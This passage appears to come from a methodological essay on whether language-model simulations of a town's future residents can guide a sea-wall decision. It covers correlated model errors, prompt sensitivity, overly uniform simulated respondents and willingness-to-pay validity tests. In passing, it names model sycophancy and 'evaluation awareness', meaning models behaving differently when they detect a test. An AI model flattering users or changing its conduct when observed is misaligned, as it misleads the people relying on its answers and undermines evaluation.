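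Similar errors appear outside the laboratory. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, found that customers who ordered winter clothing on colder days were more likely to return it. Clothing ordered on a day 30 degrees Fahrenheit colder was about 4% more likely to be sent back.

The bias also affects guesses about other people, which is closer to what a role-player does. Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003), in *Social Projection of Transient Drive States*, asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Compared with people about to exercise, those who had just exercised were more likely to think that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger. Relatives who guess what an unconscious patient would want may make the same mistake.

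Values change over decades, unlike hunger and thirst, which pass within hours. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years or how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported for the same decade of life. In a smaller study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago that week.

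Critics have raised two main objections. The first is that people may misremember their past selves and exaggerate how much they have changed, in which case the reports are wrong and the predictions may be accurate. Quoidbach and colleagues could check the personality results against a survey that had measured the same people about ten years apart, but for values and tastes they relied on what people remembered.

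The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made the second objection on his blog. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 4 out of 7, and in ten years she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or at 5. Her best single guess is 4, so her predicted change is zero. But her rating is certain to move by one point, so a group of people like her will report an average change of one point when they look back. Predicted and reported change would differ greatly even though nobody was under any illusion. In symbols, |E[X] − x| can never be larger than E|X − x|, where *x* is today's rating and *X* the later one.

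I find the second objection persuasive against part of the evidence, though it doesn't explain why people would pay so much for a concert by a band they may no longer like. By the same reasoning, a role-player who speaks as a resident of 2080 and gives an answer close to today's average may be making a sensible guess about an uncertain future. A council should ask role-players for a range, because it would be a mistake to treat that one answer as firm.

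Neither line of research shows how good role-players are. A whole population can be easier to predict than one person, because individual changes partly cancel out. The imagined journey to 2060 is meant to make people less attached to the present, but nobody has shown that it reduces projection bias.

### When both sides make the same mistake

Role-players have learned about the future from much the same sources as a language model. Write the true share of residents who will want the wall as *t*, the error that the model and the role-players have in common as *s*, and their separate errors as *a* and *b*. Then

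model = t + s + a

role-players = t + s + b

model − role-players = a − b

Comparing the model with human role-players doesn't reveal an error they share. If 30% of the residents of 2080 will want the wall, but the model's figure is 80% and the role-players' is 78%, the two figures differ by only 2 points even though both are wrong by about 50.

There are good reasons to expect a large *s*. Projection bias would pull human answers towards the present, and in the tests on past surveys, models also understated how far opinion moves. Students may try to please their professors, and models are prone to sycophancy, so a question about protecting future generations encourages both to give the same generous answer. The model's training text may also include published accounts of Future Design workshops, which would have exposed it to what imaginary future people usually propose.

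A match is still useful evidence about *a* and *b*, because the model's figure would probably be far from the role-players' if it had misread the scenario or if its answer reflected some peculiarity that its developers introduced in post-training.

Agreement with human role-players can also validate a more modest claim, that the model predicts what living people say when asked to speak for the future. Researchers can check this claim by asking the role-players. A small town that can't afford six months of meetings might reasonably use such a model to prepare a shorter series, as long as the council described the output as an imitation of a workshop.

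When the model and the role-players disagree, the gap shows how wrong at least one of them must be. If the model's figure is 80% and the role-players' is 40%, at least one is off by 20 points or more. But the council can't tell which one to discard unless one of them has a record, such as a good score against past surveys. Without a record, averaging the two at 60% would guarantee an error of no more than 20 points only if the truth lay between them.

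### What role-players might know that a model does not

Defenders of role-play can reply that people know things nobody has written down. A resident of Yahaba knows which fields have no one left to farm them and which neighbours would refuse to move. Residents also pay the water rates they propose to raise, and when they disagree they can ask one another why. A model working only from text has none of this, so on this view the role-players are the better standard, and a model that disagrees with them is probably missing something.

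This is a strong argument for listening to role-players' reasons and a weaker one for trusting their percentages. If someone in the future group points out that a wall would trap rainwater behind it, an engineer can check that now, whether or not the speaker is right about public opinion in 2080. But role-players' local knowledge describes the present town, and their stakes are in the present too. In the experiment by Kamijo and colleagues, the representatives' pay depended on what the present group took, which may be why ten of 33 ended up favouring option A.

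The council could also give the model the role-players' reasons. If the model forecast past surveys better when given such reasons from people at the time, the reasons would contain information about later preferences that the model lacked. If its forecasts stayed the same, the reasons might still help the council decide what to build.

### The comparison nobody has published

No published study appears to put the same questions to a language model and to human role-players of a future generation. The closest project, which Maruyama describes in *The Transformation of Environmental Ethics through Generative AI*, would have a model draw on scientific documents to act as a "virtual future generation", so that more people can take part than in a workshop. Maruyama plans to analyse people's arguments before and after they talk with the model, to see how their environmental ethics shift. Like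 the Japanese experiments, this would measure influence on living people.

Some evidence suggests that many models would not even reproduce the shift that the role produces in people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) tested whether models change their choices between earlier and later rewards when a prompt asks for a future-oriented or a present-oriented view. Apart from DeepSeek's reasoning model and Grok-3 mini, the models largely failed to adjust. Some, including GPT-4o, discounted later rewards more heavily when told to think about the future, the opposite of the intended effect. The prompts did not ask the models to play anyone in particular, and newer models may do better.

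*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* already provides a suitable study design for living people. It takes simulated citizens through the same survey and discussion procedure as the real South Korean panel and compares the two at every stage. It also tests whether the agents change their minds because of what other agents say or would have done so anyway. A simulated workshop could produce a lively discussion and a plausible final vote even if the discussion didn't affect the agents' views, and comparing only the final answers would miss this.

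### A fair comparison

A version for future generations would give the people and the model the same written scenario for the town in 2080 and the same questions. Everyone would answer twice, first as themselves and then as a resident of 2080. The first set matters because role-players may simply repeat their own opinions. If a model matched them in both roles, it might only be good at predicting the opinions of living people.

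A second panel of human role-players, working separately, would show how closely two groups of people agree, and a model can't reasonably be expected to match a panel more closely than that. The panels would have to be much larger than those in Yahaba. Chance alone can move a percentage by about 19 points either way with 26 people, and by about 5 points with 400. Facilitators should follow a script, since Saijo notes that they can steer a discussion without meaning to.

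Comparing reasons needs more care than comparing percentages. Researchers would transcribe the human discussions, edit the model's answers to a similar length and style, mix the two, and have at least two coders label the arguments in each passage without knowing its source. In the study by Kamijo and colleagues, trained coders agreed fairly well on whether a statement supported an option, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). For statements against an option, kappa was only about 0.4. With agreement that low, an apparent difference between people and models could easily be due to disagreement between coders.

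None of this would reveal the shared error, because detecting it requires a case where the answer is known. The looking-back stage of Future Design suggests how to find one, since people alive today are the future generation of 1975. Researchers could pick thirty coastal towns that voted on sea defences around that time and survey the residents who have grown up since. They would then give role-players from elsewhere and the model an unnamed description of each town as it was before the vote. Both would answer as residents fifty years on, and researchers would check their answers against the survey.

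The role-players and the model both know how the world has changed since 1975, and this leakage would inflate both their scores. The researchers should also check whether the model can name any of the towns. But the thirty towns would allow a direct test of whether agreement indicates accuracy. If the average error were much smaller in the towns where the model and the role-players gave similar figures, the council could give agreement some weight. If the errors were just as large there as in the other towns, the council should ignore it.

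Yahaba offers a cleaner test, though in only one town, because its role-players gave their answers in 2015 and 2017, before anyone knew the outcome. A model whose training text ends in 2014 could answer the same questions, if researchers could find one trained on enough Japanese text. Children who were between 7 and 17 in 2015 are now adults, and the town could ask them about the park and the water rates. However, they would be answering only about a quarter of the way from 2015 to 2060, and they grew up in a town that the role-players had already helped to change.

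## What does it show when several models give the same answer?

When a language model and human role-players agree, both may be making the same mistake. For a second opinion, the council could put its question to ten different models, which would cost very little. Suppose all ten forecast that about 80% of residents in 2080 will say the town should have built the wall. How much stronger this evidence is than a single forecast depends on whether the models' errors are independent.

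### Four ways to ask again

An answer is stable if it stays the same when a researcher changes something that should not matter. Researchers can change four such things, and an answer may stay the same under some of these changes but not others.

| What the researcher changes | Example | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random draw | Ask one model the same question 100 times | Any single reply was partly chance |
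| The wording | "You are a resident of 2080" or "What will a resident of 2080 say?" | The answer depends on the phrasing |
| The model | Ask models from several developers | At least one of the models is wrong |
| The version | Ask last year's release and this year's | Changes in training affected the answer |

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is the easiest test and the least informative. A language model picks each word at random according to probabilities it calculates, and a setting called temperature controls how much the picks can vary. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same reply every time, so a hundred identical replies may reflect only the setting.

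Even when replies vary, the variation is a poor guide to a model's mistakes. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, then compared the estimated differences between countries with real survey results. For five of the six models, when one estimate was accurate and another was not, the inaccurate one had the more variable replies only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

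### What averaging removes

Suppose *n* models have random errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*. At *r* = 0 the models err independently, and at *r* = 1 they always err together. Averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent models:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation r, the average of *n* models has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of *m* independent models has variance σ²/m. The effective number of models is the *m* that makes these variances equal.

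With ten models and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2. If one model's random error is typically 10 points, averaging ten independent models would reduce it to about 3 points, but averaging these ten reduces it only to about 9. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.25 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of models that judge other models' answers.

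Averaging does nothing at all to a bias that every model shares. If the bias is *c*, the expected squared error of the average is

c² + (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r)

If every model overstates support for the wall by 20 points on top of its random error, the typical error is about 22 points for one model and still about 22 for the average of ten correlated models. Even the average of an unlimited number of independent models would be off by 20 points.

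The council could not see this from the forecasts. With these numbers, the ten forecasts would typically lie within 4 or 5 points of their average, while that average was typically 22 points from the truth. As with the role-players, close agreement shows only that the errors the forecasts do not share are small.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A council that consults only the best models may therefore pick the models whose errors overlap most.

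Agreement between successive versions of a model can be even weaker evidence. Two of the Meta models in the comparison, one apparently built on the other, gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

Shared mistakes also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models gave.

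In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent models. Their answers were still more reliable when all nine agreed, which happened on 319 of 1,000 items. They were right on 90.9% of those, while the models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items. But nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

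Forecasts are closer to the council's problem than sentences with agreed answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) scored three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. This figure probably overstates the problem, because every forecaster is scored against the same outcome. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if 50% was a reasonable answer each time. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is harder to explain away. A model could be too ready to answer yes to the council's question about the wall as well.

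Choosing models that differ from one another helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how alike 38 models' open-ended writing was by testing how much space a compression program saved when it compressed two models' texts together. It also compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, using a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167, and pairs with the least similar scored 0.086. These figures look low because the chance level already accounts for wrong answers that attract most models. The scale therefore leaves out the errors that nearly every model makes, which are of greatest concern for the council.

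Zerhoudi measured such errors in six models' simulations of survey respondents. Of the variation in the errors, 58% was common to all six models, so averaging their answers could remove at most the other 42%. About two-thirds of the common part was also the same in every country. If the models overstated support for some answer in Mexico, they tended to overstate it in Poland and Japan too.

This regularity let Zerhoudi remove part of the bias by estimating the models' average error on each question from real answers in seven countries, then subtracting it from their estimates for the other five. The estimates for those five had been off by an average of 19.4 points, and the correction reduced this to 12.9. The models disagreed with each other just as much after the correction, because subtracting the same number from every model's estimate does not change the gaps between them. Their level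 of agreement therefore could not show that the corrected estimates were more accurate.

### The same knowledge with a different prompt or training

Two prompts can ask a model for the same guess in different ways. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this on 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of language and country. Depending on the prompt, they told the model that its user came from the country, told it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how a person from there would answer. The table gives the average distance between the model's answers and the real ones, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible).

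| Model | Local language only | User from the country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.341 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.319 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.348 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.345 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

The prediction prompt gave the most accurate answers for three of the four models, which supports the suggestion by Anthis and colleagues to address the model as an expert instead of asking it to play a role. The gains were small compared with how much the answers moved. The prediction prompt shifted GPT-5.4's answers by 0.261 from those it gave in English with no country named, but brought them only 0.073 closer to the real ones. The distances could not fall to zero, because the model gave one answer where real people gave several. Claude's accuracy was almost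 identical under all three prompts that named a country, but its answers were no closer to the real ones than the other models' were, so a score that barely changes between prompts may still be mediocre.

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found a clearer case of two methods agreeing on the wrong answer. They simulated the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey with GPT-5.4, once with the questions in small batches and once with all of them in a single prompt. On 24 of 27 questions, both methods missed the real average in the same direction. When asked how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10, the simulated Singaporeans averaged 6.0 with one method and 6.2 with the other, while the real average was 4.1.

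Post-training can also change a model's answers. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, compared six open models before and after post-training and concluded that neither version was better for every simulation. They also review evidence that post-training makes a model's replies to one prompt less varied, but makes its answers less consistent when the prompt changes slightly, especially on controversial topics. Repeated runs of the same prompt would not reveal this sensitivity to wording.

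*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on matching the task to the state of the model. The researchers used 59 questions about the economy that the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2019. They either had a model answer as many individuals and added up the replies, or asked it directly for the percentages, and measured error by total variation distance.

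| Model | Error when speaking as individuals | Error when stating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B before post-training | 27 points | 22 points |
| Olmo 32B after post-training | 43 points | 19 points |

When answering as individuals, neither version did better than assuming that equal numbers of people choose every option, which gives an error of 27 points. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on stating percentages, had an error of 14 points.

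Developers often revise post-training between versions. If a forecast for 2080 moves from 80% in the spring to 65% in the autumn, the new model may have learned something relevant, such as the results of a recent survey, or the developer may equally have changed how readily the model agrees with its users. The council could not tell which from the two figures.

### When disagreement is useful

Disagreement between models can show which of their estimates need checking. Zerhoudi's study compared pairs of estimates, one clearly within 10 points of the truth and the other clearly outside. The models disagreed more on the inaccurate estimate in 71% of pairs when estimating one country's percentage, and in 87% when estimating the difference between two countries. Disagreement works better for differences because an error the models share cancels in the subtraction if it is the same in both countries,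 leaving fewer errors that disagreement cannot detect.

The council could use the same principle by estimating the difference in support between a town with a wall and a town without one. If the models overstate support for sea defences by 20 points in both scenarios, the difference is still correct. However, Zerhoudi compared countries that pollsters had surveyed, and nobody has shown that a model's bias stays the same between two imagined futures. A model's bias toward agreeable answers might be much stronger when the prompt describes an unprotected town.

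Low disagreement between models does not make an estimate reliable either. Only about half of Zerhoudi's comparisons between countries gave a clear verdict, and 63.7% of those were off by more than 10 points. Excluding the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement lowered this only to 54.8%.

Disagreement between prompts instead shows that the council's answer depends on how someone chose to write the prompt. Suppose the council asks four models in two ways and gets these invented results.

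| | Share of simulated residents who want the wall | Predicted share of residents who will want it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 91% | 64% |
| Model B | 88% | 58% |
| Model C | 94% | 61% |
| Model D | 90% | 66% |

A test with only one wording would show the four models agreeing to within 6 or 8 points, and would miss the gap of about 28 points on average between the two wordings. At least one wording is therefore badly wrong for every model. Rather than average the two results, the council should find out which wording has done better on questions with known answers. Until it knows, it should treat the forecast as unsettled.

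### Simulated residents who agree too much

Repeating a forecast for a town should give about the same percentage each time, as repeating a good survey does, but the simulated residents should disagree about the wall, as real residents would. If all 500 simulated residents want the wall in each of ten repeats, the estimate stays at 100% only because the residents are all alike. In a town where 60% want the wall, the percentage would vary by about 2 points from one random sample of 500 people to the next.

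Lam and colleagues found this kind of uniformity in the Singapore simulation. On average, the simulated answers kept only 23% to 24% of the real standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. On eight of the 27 questions, they did not vary at all. For example, every simulated person thought that cheating on benefits was never justifiable, while real Singaporeans averaged 2.5 on the ten-point scale. The simulation kept the most variation, about two-thirds, on homosexuality, an openly contested subject in Singapore. This suggests that simulated people disagree mainly on subjects where published writing disagrees. Since few people write in favour of letting the sea in, a simulated town may look more united on sea defences than a real one.

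Giving the model more detail about each person or running it more often doesn't restore the missing variety. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated Europeans from the personal details of real survey respondents. Those details accounted for 19% of the variation in the real people's answers to 15 attitude questions. On the same scale, they accounted for 47% in the simulations with GPT-5-mini and 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Real people with the same job, age and values still differ a great deal, but the model mostly gives the typical answer for that description. Repeated runs of the same prompt produced only 12% as much variation as the details left unexplained in real people, so a hundred runs of one simulated resident are more like repeated answers from one person than answers from a hundred neighbours.

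Random variation in a model's answers cannot stand in for differences between people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulations with Americans who had answered the same political questions twice, ten days apart. The real people moved from one side of the scale to the other in 8.1% of cases. Respondents simulated on the model Qwen with common prompting methods did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, about twice as often. On another model, Gemma, most types of simulated respondent switched sides less often than people did. A council that simulates its residents could therefore see too much or too little change of opinion, depending on which model it uses.

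Among the same simulated Americans, views on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people. Raising the temperature or telling the model to avoid stereotypes weakened these correlations, but mostly by making each simulated person's answers more random. Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each simulated person lasting characteristics, including how closely they follow politics and which issues they disagree with their own party about. On Qwen, these respondents switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the rate for real people. The correlations between their opinions still matched those of real Americans less closely than a second sample of real Americans would be expected to.

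Near-unanimity can be accurate, since almost everyone in 2080 will probably want clean water. For comparison, the council can ask today's residents the same question. If today's residents split 55% to 45% over the wall and the simulated residents of 2080 split 99% to 1%, whoever ran the simulation should be able to explain why the disagreement nearly disappeared. The council also needs to know who is in the minority, since they might be the people who would lose the beach or those still paying for the wall.

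### What a stability report should contain

A report for the council would need more than the statement that the result was "consistent across models". It should include:

- the exact question and scenario, the name, version and temperature of every model, the date of each run, and all the prompts the researchers tried, including those that gave awkward results
- the share of replies for each answer option and the share of refusals, because models can decline to answer quite often (Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts used by Wedgwood and colleagues)
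- separate ranges for repeated runs, wordings, models and versions, since a single combined range would hide which change moved the answer
- the spread of opinion among the simulated residents, next to the spread among the town's present residents on the same question
- the same models' errors on survey questions with known answers, the correlation between those errors, and the effective number of models that follows from it
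- the average of those errors with its sign, which shows whether the models lean the same way

To avoid leakage, the survey questions should come from after the release of every model in the panel.

For the invented results above, the ranges might be 2 points across runs, 8 across models and 28 across wordings. If the four models' errors on recent questions had a correlation of 0.6, the panel would give about as much information as 1.4 independent models. A fifth model would raise that to about 1.5, so the council would do better to spend the money on finding out which wording's results to trust.

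## What can be checked when there is no answer to compare with?

Simulated answers can be checked for consistency with each other. If a model's simulated residents of 2080 would pay more to protect one street than to protect the whole town, including that street, we can tell that something has gone wrong without waiting for 2080. Economists have used such checks for decades to judge what people say they would pay for things that nobody sells.

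### How economists value a clean river

A clean river has no market price to show what people would give up to have it. Some people value a river they will never visit, and their purchases don't reveal that value either. Economists call this passive-use value, and it can be very large. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, one estimate put the loss from cancelled recreation at $4 million, while a state-funded survey found that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) reports both figures. Carson was principal investigator for the economic part of the government's claim.

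The survey method is contingent valuation, in which an interviewer describes a programme, such as escort tugs for oil tankers, names the tax that would pay for it, and asks for a yes-or-no vote. Different people are given different tax amounts. The share voting yes at each amount gives a demand curve, and the amount at which the vote splits evenly is the median willingness to pay.

Economists judge these surveys by several kinds of validity, which *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2016) sets out in its recommendations for good practice. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) has since applied the same concepts to language models. The last column below applies them to the town.

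| Concept | Meaning in a survey | Example for the residents of 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | The survey describes the good, the payment and the decision clearly | The prompt states the height of the wall, who repays the loan and until when |
| Construct validity (theoretical) | Answers move as theory predicts | Support falls as the cost rises |
| Construct validity (convergent) | Different measures of the same value agree | A yes-or-no vote and a question about the highest acceptable cost give similar figures |
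| Criterion validity | Answers match something closer to the truth, such as real payments | Impossible before 2080 |
| Reliability | Repeating the survey gives the same answer | Runs and model versions agree |
| Incentive compatibility | People do best by answering truthfully | Hints about what the council wants make no difference |
| Consequentiality | People believe that their answers may affect the decision and that they would have to pay | The model answers alike whether the prompt describes an exercise or a real vote |

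Economists can sometimes test criterion validity by comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. In one Norwegian study, people said they would pay more to join an environmental organisation than they actually paid. Carson cites a review of such experiments in which the median ratio of stated to real payments was 1.35. He objects that researchers usually tell people in these experiments that their answers will have no effect, while people taking a good survey are told that the government will use the results. He also compared survey estimates with estimates based on people's behaviour, such as what they spend on travel to a fishing site. Across 616 comparisons, the survey estimates averaged 0.89 times the behavioural ones.

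A language model pays no tax, whatever it answers, so Alexander and Kling treat incentives and consequences as open questions that researchers can test. They link incentives to sycophancy, and consequences to evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to behave differently when it detects a test.

### The dispute over scope

Exxon sponsored research that found contingent valuation unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the US rules for oil-spill claims, then appointed a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) accepted that nobody could check a passive-use value against external evidence. They called some form of internal consistency "the least we would need" to have any confidence in the answers.

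In one particularly worrying study, people offered on average as much to save 2,000 migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. It is odd to pay a fair sum for the first 2,000 birds and nothing for the next 198,000, even though each extra bird may matter less than the one before. Critics suggested that people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause.

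A scope test offers a smaller good to one group and a larger one to another, to see whether their answers differ. Arrow and colleagues said they would judge a survey unreliable if its answers varied too little with the size of the good. They concluded that surveys which followed their guidelines could be the starting point for a court's assessment of damages.

Carson argues that the bird study was badly designed. The study also told people that the three numbers were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which sound much alike. When another economist, Michael Hanemann, repeated it with 1% and 10%, people offered considerably more for the larger number. Carson had earlier found 30 tests in which willingness to pay did respond to scope. In two large surveys, people valued the larger good at almost twice as much as the smaller one.

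Diamond and Hausman (*Contingent Valuation*, 1994) wanted surveys to pass a stricter adding-up test. If people would pay £100 for a short wall and then £60 to extend it, they should be willing to pay £160 for the long wall built all at once. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed, and they thought respondents lacked preferences, a problem better questionnaires would not fix. Hausman (*Contingent Valuation*, 2012) later thought the method was "hopeless" and that respondents were often "inventing their answers on the fly". Carson replies that students in an experiment failed the adding-up test with coffee and pizza, which they bought regularly.

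Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) answered Hausman in *From Hopeless to Curious?* but did not claim that the method's supporters had won. Johnston and colleagues note that economists still draw opposite conclusions from the same scope tests, and they advise judging a study on all the evidence instead of a single result.

The council would face the same uncertainty over a failed test. The prompt might have described the wall badly, as Carson thinks the survey described the birds, or the model's figure might reflect only approval of sea defences. Rewriting the prompt can help distinguish these explanations, as long as the researcher reports every version.

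### Six models and a water-quality survey

Alexander and Kling used a survey that Christian Vossler, Kling and others published in 2023. Households in the basins of the upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers voted on improvements in water quality, measured from level 1 (natural) to level 6 (extreme degradation). Each household would pay a yearly tax for five years.

The researchers prompted each model to advise a family of four with a stated income, rather than to answer as a householder. The model could reason freely but had to end with a yes or no. The adviser role lets the researchers count a failed scope test as an error, because an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has made a mistake, whereas a person who fails the test may simply have trouble with the question.

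The nine scenarios combined three improvements with three places. One improvement raised every area by one level, another raised all the worse areas to level 3, and the third raised them to level 2, which includes everything in the level 3 plan and more. The places were the family's own watershed (the land that drains into its local waters), an equally large watershed elsewhere, and the full region, which is about 25 times larger and contains the family's home. Each of the six models voted ten times on every combination of the nine scenarios, ten taxes from $20 to $3,000, and three incomes. That made 2,700 votes per model and 16,200 in all, of which the researchers could not read two.

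They scored willingness to pay as the first tax at which fewer than half of the votes were yes. As a second measure, they fitted a curve to the votes:

P(yes at tax *t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β*t*)))

β measures how quickly support falls as the tax rises. The vote splits evenly when α − β*t* is zero, so the median willingness to pay is α/β. If β is close to zero, the curve is flat and the model has no measurable willingness to pay. The table gives the fitted values, in dollars a year, for the one-level improvement and a family earning $75,000.

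| | Own watershed | Watershed elsewhere | Full region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,155 | 462 | 1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,623 | 925 | 2,066 |
| GPT-4o | 3,156 (above the highest tax) | 936 | 2,524 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flat | 677 | Flat |
| GPT-4o mini | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Average of human respondents | 316 | 165 | 300 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round draws, even at the highest tax, which would take 4% of the family's income every year. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that tax. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the price of improving a watershed elsewhere but voted yes at almost any price for the family's own. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, gave clear demand curves throughout. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the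 time.

The tests of scope and income gave these results:

- The level 2 plan should be worth at least as much as the level 3 plan that it contains. The only violation came from Haiku, and it was small enough to be chance.
- A watershed elsewhere should be worth less than the family's own, and it was in all 33 comparisons that could be scored.
- The full region should be worth at least as much as the watershed inside it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every scored comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight.
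- Willingness to pay should rise with income, and it never fell in 69 comparisons.

Some of these passes mean little. When a model still favoured both plans at $3,000, the researchers could not rank them and left the pair out, so a model that nearly always votes yes has few chances to fail. They also did not swap the order of the answers, though they plan to, and a general lean towards yes might explain the flat curves.

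The models did worse when the researchers compared different measures of the same value. When the researchers asked for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote, Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it had voted yes to $3,000 for a poorer family. Its answers were 2.8 times as high when they let it reason first.

The newest models also gave much higher values than people did. Averaged over the nine scenarios, they were about four times the human averages for Claude Sonnet 5 and about six times for GPT-5.6 Terra. The models' values also rose too steeply with income. In surveys, people's willingness to pay for the environment usually rises by a smaller percentage than their income does, but between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, the models' values rose at least in proportion to income, and in the steepest case more than fivefold.

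The human averages might have failed one of the tests. For all three improvements, people valued the full region slightly less than their own watershed (for example, $300 versus $316 in the table). The gaps are about the size of the statistical error, and respondents' watersheds varied in size, so this is weak evidence that people ignored scope. But a model that imitated the respondents perfectly would have scored worse on that test than two models whose values were several times too high.

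### The same tests for the residents of 2080

The simplest test for the town is to vary the harm that residents inherit. Suppose the council decides against the wall, which would have cost each household £300 a year. A researcher asks two models what share of residents in 2080 will say the town should have built it, and gets these hypothetical results.

| What the town inherits | Model A | Model B |
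|---|---|---|
| Sea 10 cm higher, no floods | 86% | 35% |
| Sea 30 cm higher, one bad flood | 85% | 58% |
| Sea 50 cm higher, a flood most winters | 87% | 80% |

The models give similar figures in the last row, but the other rows show that Model A's figure hardly depends on what happens to the town, so it is as uninformative as Haiku's 600 yes votes. The researcher should then keep the sea at 50 cm and raise the cost from £100 a year to £5,000. If support stays near 80%, the figure probably reflects a general liking for sea defences, whatever they cost. The range tested has to be wide, because support that starts at 98% has almost no room to rise.

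A scope test for the town could compare a wall around the harbour street with a wall around the whole town, at the same cost per household. Support for the larger wall should be at least as high. The researcher could also compare protection until 2100 with protection until 2130. In both cases, the larger option must provide everything the smaller one does and bring no new drawback. If the larger wall also destroys the beach, residents could reasonably prefer the smaller one.

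Each question needs a separate conversation. Arrow and colleagues rejected asking one person about several sizes of damage, because the answers would then be forced to differ in the expected way. A model that sees both walls in one prompt can likewise put its two numbers in the right order, regardless of how it would have answered each question alone.

Detecting small gaps also takes many runs. Suppose 62% of simulated residents support the harbour wall and 51% support the wall around the town. With 100 answers to each question, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 11-point gap could be chance. With 400 answers to each, the standard error is about 3.5 points and the model has very probably failed. Alexander and Kling had only ten votes at each tax in each scenario, so the standard error of a single share was about 16 points. They recorded their predictions for the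 income and full-region tests before their second round, and researchers testing a simulated town should do the same.

The wording of the council's instructions to the model should not affect the forecast. For example, the forecast should stay the same if the researcher lists "no" before "yes" or writes "in 54 years" instead of "in 2080". Models often fail such checks. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers what models would pay for various features from the choices they make. In that study, smaller models often favoured an option because of its position in the list, and paraphrasing the questions made the estimates vary widely.

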